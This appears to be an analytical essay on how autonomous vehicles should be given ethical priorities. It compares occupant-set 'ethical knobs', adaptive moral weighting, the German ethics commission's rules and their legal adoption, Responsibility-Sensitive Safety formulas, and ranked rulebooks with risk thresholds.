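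An extreme setting produces much worse results. If the occupant values their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain rather than swerve and expose the occupant to a 2% risk of death, even though swerving would most probably kill nobody.

Pedestrians do not control the knob and have not agreed to its use. Contissa and colleagues reply that a selfish setting should at least mean a higher insurance premium or more limited cover. A higher premium would discourage extreme settings and help pay compensation. But paying an insurer does not secure the pedestrian's consent, and under this scheme a rich occupant could afford to endanger strangers more than a poor one could.

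A defender of the knob could argue that people already buy safety at other people's expense. Evans and colleagues note that an SUV protects its occupants but does more damage to other vehicles. This makes the knob less novel, though it may only be a reason to worry about SUVs. Contissa and colleagues also want the law to limit how selfish a setting may be, which answers the objection better than the premium does. But the tighter the limit, the more of the decision passes from the occupant to the legislature.

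Letting occupants choose also creates a collective problem. Each occupant is a little safer on the egoistic setting whatever others choose, but occupants are also pedestrians for part of the day. If they all choose egoistic, they may all end up less safe than if they had all chosen impartial. Gogoll and Müller, whom Contissa and colleagues cite, therefore favour one mandatory setting. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for having neither personal nor mandatory settings, although in ordinary traffic a car without a labelled setting still distributes risk.

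Even impartial rules can require different actions. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that must either go straight on, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Under a rule that minimises expected deaths, the car goes straight on (0.9 deaths rather than 1.8), but under a rule that minimises the highest risk to any one person, it swerves (60% rather than 90%). Both rules treat the four people as equals. Contissa and colleagues prefer going straight on, because someone who did not know which of the four they would be would face a 22.5% chance of death instead of 45%.

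### Fuzzy reasoning about who should drive

Neither valences nor the knob would have the car work out its own rules. Narayanan (2019) tries to get closer to that in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, which addresses when a car may take control from a human driver and when it should hand control back. Taking over may prevent a crash, but it also overrides the driver.

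Narayanan uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A speed of 40 mph or less is fully "low risk", 80 mph or more is fully "high risk", and 60 mph is half of each. The car rates its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane in a similar way. One part of the program represents duty and rates taking control from the driver as right or wrong. Another represents consequences, including the effect on the driver's autonomy, and rates taking control as good or bad. Each part has only two principles. Taking control is wrong (or bad) if all three readings are low risk, and right (or good) if all three are high risk. A controller then combines the two ratings.

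To test the design, Narayanan varied the three readings in artificial cycles, with speed rising and falling between 0 and 100 mph. Of 308 samples, 227 gave no ethical reason to take over, 61 favoured taking over and 20 fell in a grey area. A rule-learning program then extracted explicit rules from these results. Under one rule, roughly, the car should take over above 66 mph when the lane reading is above 8 out of 10 and the distance reading is at least 5. The car could use the same rules to decide when to hand control back. Narayanan hopes machines could generate moral rules this way without absorbing human prejudice from training data.

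The experiment gives little support to that hope. The learned rules classified all 308 samples correctly, but the samples came from Narayanan's own formulas, with settings chosen for demonstration, so the program only recovered its designer's assumptions. The counts also don't show how often a real car should intervene, because the simulation sampled more often when its values were changing quickly.

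The design also has no information about the driver, whose autonomy it is supposed to respect, so it cannot distinguish a drunk driver from one rushing to hospital. If somebody drives at 90 mph in the middle of the lane with a clear road ahead, neither principle applies at all. A car would most need judgment in mixed cases like this one.

Narayanan also tested a dilemma between hitting a pedestrian in the road and swerving on to the pavement, where someone else might die. The program gave weight to the pedestrian's age, which Narayanan calls uncontroversial, despite the German commission's view. Narayanan set the threshold between swerving and going straight on at the median output of the 26 samples, so about half the cases had to fall on each side, whatever the moral principles were.

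### Letting context shift the weight of moral theories

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, would let a machine change how much it relies on rival moral theories. They start from an existing method for acting under moral uncertainty, in which each theory gives every action a score and has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that can stand for the share of people who favour it. The machine multiplies each score by the theory's credence, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Szabo and Modgil extend this method by adjusting the credences to the context, separately for each action.

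Szabo and Modgil favor adjustment because ethical theories fail in different conditions. Utilitarianism is unreliable when a machine has too little time or computing power to predict the effects of its actions. Rules are quick to apply but can fail in situations that nobody anticipated. Szabo and Modgil use the well-known example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park to protect pedestrians. If someone in the park is hurt and needs an ambulance, the ambulance should obviously go in despite the rule. They conclude that a machine should give less credence to rule-based theories when a situation is new.

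Szabo and Modgil's main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, which judges actions by duties and prohibitions. The robot predicts that the blockade will last and that the insulin will save more lives, but it can do little to check these predictions. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence for the insulin option by 0.1, which reduces it to 0.06 and leaves deontology at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, the credences are about 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient option they stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because the result of that rescue is clear.

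The method can produce a strange result. In a variant with two forms of utilitarianism, the insulin scores higher than the patient on both theories, by 1 to 0 on one and by 4 to 3 on the other. After the adjustment, the totals are:

- Insulin: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- Patient: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.6

The robot saves the patient, even though both theories favour the insulin. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of similar methods can produce this kind of result. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't regard it as a flaw. But it is a poor basis for a decision, like comparing the marks of two exam papers when a strict examiner marked most of one and a generous examiner most of the other.

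If the robot's forecast about the blockade is unreliable, it can also take the simpler step of lowering its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save. A utilitarian would do that anyway, and it doesn't change the moral weights. When there is no time even for a rough estimate, using a simple rule makes sense, but designers can write that rule in advance. Szabo and Modgil offer proofs, not a simulation, and do not claim that machines ought to adjust their credences by these particular formulas.

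### Does an unforeseen situation need a new rule?

Much of the case for runtime adjustment is that designers cannot foresee everything. Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish between situations that are new to a system but that it has some means of handling, and situations that neither it nor its designers foresaw. They also treat extending old behaviour to a new situation as a different problem from changing the system's goals. A new situation may require the first without the second.

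An ambulance driver who enters a park where vehicles are banned, to reach someone bleeding to death, is using better judgment under an old rule, not adopting a new moral principle. The ban exists to keep people in the park from harm, and letting someone die there would defeat its purpose. To make the same judgment, a machine would have to identify the rule's purpose as well as follow its wording. It would sometimes get the purpose wrong, which is a good reason to write an exception once the case has come up.

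Szabo and Modgil's road example also needs less revision than they suggest. In a simulated tunnel, people judge that a car should swerve into the wall and kill its passenger instead of killing three pedestrians. The real tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, which would seriously injure one pedestrian and might injure the passenger. Szabo and Modgil argue that, given this third option, the passenger's death is more than morality can demand, and that utilitarianism therefore deserves less credence. They assume that killing the passenger would still be the best option on utilitarian grounds, but on most ways of counting harm, one death is worse than one serious injury and one possible injury. The car would then only need to detect the third option and score it with its existing weights.

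The case for a new rule would be stronger where nobody has ever set a weight. Suppose the drone's instructions protect faces and number plates, and residents discover that its heat camera shows who is at home. Using good judgment, the drone might classify this as an invasion of privacy too, but it could not determine how much environmental data to give up to avoid it, because nobody has decided that.

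Even then, the drone can fly higher for the rest of the afternoon without that becoming its policy. Dusparic and Cardozo suggest that a system that cannot meet its goal could show a human which outcomes it can still reach and propose new goals for approval. They also think that work on building ethics into such systems should come before making them fully self-guiding. A car in an unforeseen situation has to act within seconds, but people can review what happened before deciding whether every car should do the same next time.

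## The case for fixed principles

People can review a car's decision after the event, but the review comes too late for anyone the car has already hurt. Defenders of fixed principles therefore want certain limits set before a car goes on the road, and they don't want the vehicle, its maker or its user to be able to change those limits or set them aside, even for what seems a good reason. The car can still adapt its driving within the limits, for example by slowing down in rain, and lawmakers can still amend the limits by the usual process.

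### Four arguments

One argument is that fixed principles stop other people's interests from swallowing up an individual's.

1. Nobody should have to bear a serious danger merely because other people gain from it.
2. A formula that adds up benefits and harms will put one person in serious danger whenever enough other people gain.
3. Therefore some protections for individuals must lie outside the formula.

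In the earlier lorry example, crossing the line carried 2 more units of risk than waiting. Suppose a cautious legislature sets the weight on delay at only 0.1. The car will still cross once doing so saves more than 20 units of delay, which it will if the queue is long enough. A lower weight only means the queue has to be longer. A cap on the risk to any one person, however, stays the same no matter how many people are waiting.

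But somebody has to decide how much risk counts as "serious", just as somebody has to draw the line between hard and soft ethics. The cap they choose will be as open to dispute as the weight given to delay.

Another argument is about equal treatment.

1. The state should protect people equally unless a difference between them affects what they are owed.
2. Age, sex and health do not affect a person's claim not to be run over.
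3. Therefore no vehicle should protect anyone less on those grounds, whatever the situation.

Many people would dispute the second premise. The Dutch students whose choices Gros and colleagues modelled were asked to consider "fair innings", the idea that the young have a stronger claim because they have lived less. That view is respectable, but a function built from such answers could give a 75-year-old less protection because of what a sample of students thought. A fixed principle would prevent this, whereas a perfectly representative sample might not, because a majority can also be unfair to a minority.

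The argument from testing is more practical.

1. Regulators approve a vehicle on evidence of how it behaves before deployment.
2. If its priorities can change afterwards, the evidence may no longer describe the vehicle on the road.
3. Therefore the priorities on which approval depends should stay as they were.

A fixed principle can still be hard to check. Even under a rule of "no weighting by age", a neural network might brake later for children because its training data contained too few of them, and an inspector could not find this by reading the code. Testing helps only if the principle is precise enough to define what counts as a failure.

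The last argument concerns money.

1. Companies earn their revenue from passengers, not from the cyclists and pedestrians their cars pass.
2. A company that can adjust how its cars divide risk has a reason to favour passengers.
3. Therefore companies should not control the limits that protect everyone else.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A manager might trim the average wait behind lorries by two seconds every few months and have a decent reason each time. But this argument only supports taking control away from companies, which the public goal function that Reed and colleagues want would also do. The argument from testing is similarly limited, because a regulator could retest a vehicle after every revision. Defenders of fixed principles have to rely on the claims about trading people off and treating them alike to show that some considerations should never be weighed.

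### The German rules of 2017

The best-known attempt to write such principles down comes from Germany, where the transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission in 2016. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules.

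The commission's main advice was to keep cars out of dilemmas. Makers should improve sensors and brakes, design cars to drive defensively, and if necessary confine them to traffic they can handle. The better-known rules cover the dilemmas that still arise when all of these measures have failed.

Rule 7 gives human life top priority. If a car can prevent an injury to a person by damaging property or hitting an animal, its makers must program it to do so. The commission had doubts, because damage to property can also hurt people. A car might swerve into a road tanker and cause an oil spill, or bring down the power supply of a large city. To minimise injuries consistently, the car would have to predict such consequences, which was beyond the technology of the time. The commission adopted the rule anyway, because it was feasible and offered the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.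 This reasoning is sensible, but it justifies a fixed rule by its usual results, so someone who could predict the results better might fairly ask for an exception.

Rule 9 forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not kill one person to save several. Finally, it forbids people who help create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who do not.

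The ban on offsetting follows the Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because that would treat the people sacrificed as mere instruments. The ethics commission acknowledged that the judgment was controversial among lawyers and philosophers. It also observed that a constitutional state imposes absolute prohibitions only in borderline cases, such as the ban on torturing people in custody, so its argument supports only a few fixed principles.

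The commission also wrote in Rule 9 that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It distinguished this from offsetting because nobody knows who will be in the crash when the programmer writes the rule. If the rule lowers everybody's risk equally, it is in everybody's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms. The commission compared it to compulsory vaccination, which may injure a few people whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

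Contissa and colleagues reasoned similarly about someone who did not know which person in a crash they would be. This reasoning works only if everyone is equally likely to be in each position, and real road users are not. Cyclists mostly travel alone and families often travel together, so a rule that spares the larger group would tend to protect families at the expense of cyclists. The commission's condition that every road user's risk must fall equally is therefore very hard to meet, and a rule based only on the number of people would probably fail it.

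### What the commission left open

The commission's members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger. For example, a car with failed brakes might be sliding towards five people, where steering slightly would mean hitting only two of them and harming nobody outside the group. The commission thought it reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people, but it recommended further study.

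The distinction between people already in danger and people the car would newly endanger is hard to apply. If a car can steer left or right, it is unclear whether the person on the left is already in danger or only becomes so when the car turns. A programmer would have to decide this, perhaps by counting only people on the car's existing path as already in danger, and that choice could determine who dies.

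The position of passengers is also unsettled. The commission held that the state may not oblige car users to sacrifice themselves, so protecting oneself does not automatically come second to protecting innocent people. It also held that users may not sacrifice uninvolved people. These principles can conflict in the commission's own example, in which a car on a hillside road meets several children playing and can avoid them only by going over the cliff. If the children count as uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice them, but the state may not require its passenger to die for them.

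The commission explained in Rule 8 why it did not try to resolve such cases. A driver who kills one person to save another acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame, given the circumstances. The commission argued that nobody could turn this kind of judgment into a general rule in advance. That may well be right, but without a public rule, the maker's software will determine what the car on the hillside does.

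The commission was clearer about systems that keep learning while they operate. Rule 18 allows them only if they make driving safer, meet the safety requirements for vehicle control and do not undermine the other rules. The commission also suggested passing relevant situations to a central catalogue at a neutral body, which could use them to develop common standards. The members were therefore willing to let practice improve with experience, as long as cars did not learn to violate the prohibitions.

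### How the principles became law

In 2021 Germany put part of this into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, which lists what a car must be able to do to drive itself in an approved area. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the car must obey traffic law on its own and have a system for avoiding accidents. If it cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

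Section 1e does not include the ban on offsetting. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. A car that always hit the smaller group might therefore comply with section 1e, even though this would go against most of the commission's reasoning. A court could still object on constitutional grounds. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) conclude in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act does not handle unavoidable accidents well. Lütge was a member of the commission.

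The European Commission's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems has similar clauses. A system must give the highest priority to protecting human life, and may not weigh people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. The regulation also forbids putting occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle. That clause seems to rule out the egoistic end of the ethical knob, but it doesn't prevent a maker from putting the people outside first.

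Under another clause, a system's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable road users are. This is easy to reconcile with the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics if vulnerability means being on foot instead of inside a car. It is harder if the software estimates injuries well, because the same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old. Software that minimised expected injury would then treat them differently because of their age, this time favouring the older person. The regulation does not specify whether that counts as weighing people by a personal characteristic.

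In March 2026 the European Commission revised several definitions and added requirements for automated valet parking, but left the ethical clauses unchanged. A valet system may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or objects in its path or crossing it. This absolute requirement is feasible in a car park because the cars are slow, but it would be unrealistic on a motorway. It is an example of the German commission's advice to restrict the setting until the principle can hold.

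Germany has done much the same. The government's bill of January 2026, the *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, allows cars with the EU approval to meet one of the conditions for operating under section 1e. It does not change the ethical requirements, and neither do the amendments the Bundestag made before passing it in March.

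### When a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule

Section 1e also covers a situation much more common than a fatal dilemma. If the driverless car is behind the lorry on a German road and traffic law forbids it to cross the line, it may not make an exception because of the delay. It must enter a minimal risk condition, which in German law means stopping in the safest possible place and switching on its hazard lights.

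The car then contacts its technical supervisor, suggests possible manoeuvres and sends the data needed to assess them. The supervisor, a human, can approve a manoeuvre or switch the driving system off. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (2024), in *German Framework for Autonomous Driving*, explains that this person does not replace the driver and need not watch the car constantly. The car must send an alert when it needs a decision.

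If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the car has to check it and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse and remain stopped or stop again. For example, the supervisor might approve passing the lorry just before a cyclist comes round the bend, and the car would then have to wait. The supervisor can therefore help the car past an obstacle that the traffic rules alone would not let it pass, but cannot order it to endanger people.

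The EU regulation similarly allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, but not to drive the vehicle.

This procedure is attractive because the car does not rewrite its own priorities and the person who approved the exception is identifiable. But it only moves the discretion to a control room. Section 1e does not specify how long a queue has to be before the supervisor should approve crossing the line. The car's maker must also still choose a risk threshold for "endanger", because if the word covered any additional risk, the car would have to refuse every manoeuvre on a bend.

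### The duty of care

Engineers have tried to turn fixed principles into something a car can calculate. J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford University and colleagues, working with Ford, start from the duty of care that road users already legally owe one another. In ordinary traffic, the car drives lawfully and with reasonable care towards everyone. If another road user creates a danger, the car should try to avoid a collision without breaching its duty to anyone else.

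If a cyclist swerves in front of the car and the next lane is empty, the car may move into it, even if that means crossing a line. If another cyclist is riding there, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it may hit the cyclist who swerved. This choice does not depend on which cyclist is younger or whether one of them is carrying a passenger. The car may not shift the danger onto a person who was safe, so the engineers do not have to rank lives.

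Forbidding a car to breach its duty of care avoids many trolley problems, but the rule can be too strict if any added risk counts as a breach. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can save her by scraping a van in the next lane, with a very small chance of injuring the van's driver. Under the strict reading, the car must hit the child. Most people would want it to scrape the van, and "reasonable care" is probably flexible enough to allow that. But someone then has to decide how small the risk to the driver must be, which brings back some of the weighing of one person's safety against another's.

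### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye went further and expressed their principles as equations. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is based on five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The last rule closely resembles the duty-of-care approach.

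For the first rule, the model gives a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, and accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B.

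The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 metres before it responds, and by then it has sped up to 21.5 m/s. It takes another 57.8 metres to stop, and the front car takes 25. The minimum distance is therefore 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43.2 metres.

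The physics is not controversial, but people have to choose ρ, a, b and B, and the answer depends heavily on those values. Each row of the table changes one value and keeps the others as above.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 43.2 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 23.9 m |
| The front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 34.8 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 62.6 m |
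| The rear car is only sure to brake at 2.4 m/s² | 81.7 m |

The European Commission limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² for vehicles carrying standing or unrestrained passengers where no specific traffic rule applies, though it allows more in an emergency. To always stay within this limit, a bus would need to keep almost 82 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If its operator accepted harder braking, the bus could follow more closely, but its passengers would be more likely to fall.

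These choices divide risk and inconvenience among people, so they are ethical rules in the sense used here. A maker could follow the formula exactly and still halve the distance by assuming stronger brakes. Visibility raises the same problem, because the length of empty road the car needs to pass the lorry depends on how fast somebody assumes a hidden driver might be going. If passing takes seven seconds, a hidden car doing 50 km/h would travel about 97 metres in that time, and one doing 70 km/h about 136.

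Even so, the model improves on a slogan such as "safety first". A regulator can publish the four values, test whether a car keeps the resulting distance and check whether the maker has changed the values. The model also makes explicit what a car may assume about other people, which a weighted sum of harms often leaves unclear. But it guarantees only that a car will not cause this kind of crash if the assumptions hold. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, 43.2 metres will not be enough.

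### Rules for cases that nobody foresaw

Critics often argue that fixed rules fail in situations their authors never imagined. Defenders can reply that it is enough to include a rule for what the car does when no other rule applies, such as stopping or asking a human. Section 1e does this by requiring the car to recognise its system's limits and enter a minimal risk condition when it reaches them.

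The reply is less helpful when the car fails to detect a situation it cannot handle. If it misclassifies deep floodwater as a wet road, it will drive on without consulting anyone. But a car that adjusts its own priorities would make the same mistake, so this is a weak argument for runtime adjustment.

The reply also works only if stopping is safe, and often it isn't. The European Commission requires a car in this position to stop in the safest possible place and, unless there is a severe failure, to aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate takes about seven seconds and 96 metres. If the road has no hard shoulder, the car is then stationary in a lane where other drivers may not expect it.

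A car should not stop on a level crossing, in rising water or beside a burning vehicle in a tunnel, because these places are more dangerous than a live lane. Stopping could also delay treatment for a passenger who is having a heart attack. If the car has to mount the kerb to let an ambulance pass, as in one of the Law Commission's cases, waiting for a supervisor delays the ambulance. After a collision, moving the car to a safer spot could kill somebody trapped underneath.

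A rule that is safe when one car follows it can be dangerous when a whole fleet does. German law requires a car to stop if it loses its radio connection to the supervisor. If a power cut takes down the mobile network across a city, hundreds of cars may stop within minutes, and no supervisor can give them permission to move. Robotaxis have already blocked streets by stopping.

The principle that human life comes first still holds, but stopping does not always serve it. A car on a level crossing, for example, should clear the crossing before it stops. To find the safest possible place, a car must compare the danger of continuing with the danger of standing still, both for its passengers and for everyone around it, and it may have to do so without help.

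Much of that comparison can happen before the car carries a passenger. A regulator could require the maker to show where the car would stop on each stretch of road, how long a supervisor would take to answer, and what would happen if every car in the fleet stopped at once. If a stretch has nowhere safe to stop and no supervisor could answer in time, it should not be part of the car's operational design domain.

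## The case for fixed priorities with discretion beneath them

A car may be able to reach a safe place to stop only by crossing a solid line, so it has to break one rule to follow another. Supporters of layered rules want to decide in advance which rule takes priority. They rank the rules and fix the top of the ranking. People may add or revise lower-ranked rules, as long as a lower rule never overrides a higher one.

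Fixed priorities with discretion beneath them give the cyclist beyond the bend a protection that no queue of traffic can outweigh, while leaving plenty of rules that can change with place and evidence. Autili and colleagues draw a similar division between hard and soft ethics. How much protection and freedom people actually get depends on how the ranking works.

### How a rulebook works

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Each rule gives an outcome x a score, r(x), for how badly it violates some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road as well as the car's own.

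The form of the score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If any breach of a 45 km/h limit scored 1, a car that had to exceed the limit would have no reason to slow down again quickly. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the excess speed. With the second method, four seconds at 50 km/h would score 20, and four seconds at 60 km/h would score 60. They suggest scoring harm to people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still has a reason to brake.

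Even the top rule in a rulebook sets a priority rather than a strict prohibition, because a car may face only bad options and must still pick the least bad. The way violations are scored can also hide a moral choice, as weights can. A score based on total energy adds up harm across victims, which Germany's ethics commission refused to do. A score based on the worst injury to any one person would avoid this.

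One rule may rank above another, two rules may have equal rank, or the ranking may leave them unordered. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. In symbols:

x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

If the rules are ranked in a single order, the car compares outcomes on the top rule and uses the next rule only if the outcomes tie, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match.

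### The lorry under three ranked rules

Suppose the car behind the lorry ranks three rules in this order: avoid collisions, stay out of the oncoming lane, make progress. It considers three trajectories, whose scores here are invented.

| Trajectory | Impact speed (m/s) | Time in oncoming lane (s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane, clipping the lorry's open door | 3 | 0 | 5 |
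| Cross the line | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Crossing beats squeezing past because it does better on the collision rule, which ranks above the oncoming-lane rule, where it does worse. Waiting beats crossing because avoiding 6 seconds in the oncoming lane takes priority over avoiding 90 seconds of delay. Waiting also beats squeezing past, so the car waits.

A rule added below the existing ones can only break exact ties. Suppose passenger comfort becomes the fourth and lowest rule. Waiting requires sharp braking and scores 4 for discomfort, while the other trajectories score 1. The ranking of the trajectories stays the same, and would even if waiting scored 4,000, because every pair already differs on a higher rule. If the car could also wait after braking gently, with the same impact speed, lane time and delay, the original three rules could not separate the two ways of waiting. The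 comfort rule could, and the car would brake gently.

### Changing a rulebook without overturning it

Censi and colleagues allow three changes to a rulebook: adding a rule below all the others, ranking two previously unordered rules, and merging rules of equal rank into one. Merging can mean adding the rules' scores with positive weights, so a single level can still contain a small goal function. They prove that none of these changes reverses an existing strict preference. A regulator could therefore publish a basic rulebook for every country, and each country could add to it without undoing it.

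In one demonstration, the order of two rules changed the path planned for a Renault Zoe past a stationary vehicle. When staying in lane outranked keeping clear of the vehicle, the car stayed in its lane and passed close by. With the order reversed, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

Some changes fall outside the three operations. In the lorry example, the car waits as long as the lorry is there, even if the driver has gone home for the night. Censi and colleagues avoid this in their own overtaking example by ranking a rule against getting stuck above the rule on staying in lane. Adding that rule to the lorry example would rank crossing above waiting, reversing an earlier preference. This is a strength of the method, because anyone who wants the change has to argue openly for new priorities rather than present it as fine-tuning.

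Censi and colleagues also suggest learning settings such as the minimum clearance from data, so that cars pick up the local driving culture. They argue that this can never compromise safety, because the safety rules still take priority. That is true only if the top rule accounts for the danger. Suppose it scores predicted collisions, and the car predicts that a cyclist will ride in a straight line. A learned clearance of 40 centimetres would then get a perfect safety score, even though the car could hit the cyclist if they wobbled.

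### Do people rank rules this way?

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 driving rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and rules about keeping to the road, and ranked the groups. They tested the ranking on 92 scenes in which people had compared pairs of trajectories, and it agreed with the majority preference about 81% of the time. That is close to what one could hope for, since the typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

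The researchers then kept the safety-critical rules on top and re-ranked the other groups separately for each scene. Agreement rose to about 86%. In one scene, pedestrians came close to the car, and the standard ranking favoured moving away from them. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, and the new ranking put keeping the car's behaviour easy to understand above leaving extra space.

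This gives modest support to keeping the top rules fixed and letting the ones beneath them change. The researchers chose each new ranking to fit the same judgments they scored it against, so some improvement was inevitable. They also left out the rules on progress and comfort because the dataset was limited. The result therefore doesn't show whether people would rank avoiding delay strictly below safety, which is what matters in the lorry example.

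### When a tiny risk outranks everything

The lorry example used definite outcomes, but a real car has to compare risks, and two risks are almost never exactly equal. If crossing is riskier than waiting by one chance in a billion, a strict ranking makes the car wait, however long the queue. This has nearly the same effect as setting the weight on delay to zero, so the discretion beneath the top rule hardly ever affects what the car does.

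Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, answers this objection by giving each rule a threshold:

score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All risks at or below the threshold score zero, so the lower-priority rules can break the tie. The designer also chooses how to measure risk, for example by the average outcome or the worst one.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep going, slow gently, brake hard to a stop, or move over a metre. There is at least a 0.1% chance that someone steps out. If the car slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some people will think the car is letting them cross. Braking hard raises it to 2%, but the car stops in time. Moving over also avoids a collision. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and staying in lane second,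 above traffic flow and comfort.

| What the thresholds allow | Best option |
|---|---|
| A 0.1% chance of a collision, no leaving the lane | Keep going |
| A smaller chance of a collision, no leaving the lane | Brake hard |
| A smaller chance of a collision, up to 1 m outside the lane | Move over |
| A worst-case impact at 48 km/h, no leaving the lane | Slow gently |

The ranking is the same in every row, but each of the four options is best under some threshold. Nobody would legislate for a 48 km/h impact with a pedestrian, yet the method works the same way with that setting as with the others. Much of the moral decision is therefore now made in choosing the thresholds rather than the ranking.

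Thresholds also treat nearly equal risks very differently. Suppose a car may accept a one-in-a-million chance of a collision each time it passes an obstruction. It will run a risk of 0.9 in a million to save one second, even if a safer plan is available, but refuse a risk of 1.1 in a million even if taking it would save a whole queue an hour. Small risks also add up, so a regulator would have to set the threshold with the whole fleet in mind. A fleet that passed 100,000 obstructions a day at the threshold could expect a collision about every ten days.

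Even so, thresholds let lower-priority rules influence the car's plan. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies them to a simulated motorway merge. The car's starting plan already met the collision threshold, so the program moved to the next rule and adjusted the plan until the driver behind would not have to brake harder than that rule allowed. The search took about 50 milliseconds, excluding risk estimation.

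Solving each priority level in turn is slow for a car that replans ten times a second, so engineers can instead replace the ranking with very unequal weights. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), from Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, gives violations of safety rules a weight of 100 million, traffic rules 100,000, comfort 100 and efficiency 1.

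In 150 simulated scenes based on real traffic, their controller complied with safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, against 93.7% for the recorded human drivers. When they made all the weights equal, the average gap grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million widened it slightly further, to 1.03 points, so the improvement came from the order of the rules rather than from heavy penalties.

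But with weights, a large enough benefit to a lower priority can outweigh a safety violation, as Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge. The penalties also grow with the square of the violation, so very small violations add almost no penalty. The controller entered its collision buffer, a safety margin rather than an actual crash, in 2.5% of time steps. This may be good engineering, but a regulator who has promised the public that safety always comes first should know that the software doesn't always put it first.

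### Britain's draft safety principles

The law can also fix some requirements and leave others open. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Parliament fixed two aims in the Act. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

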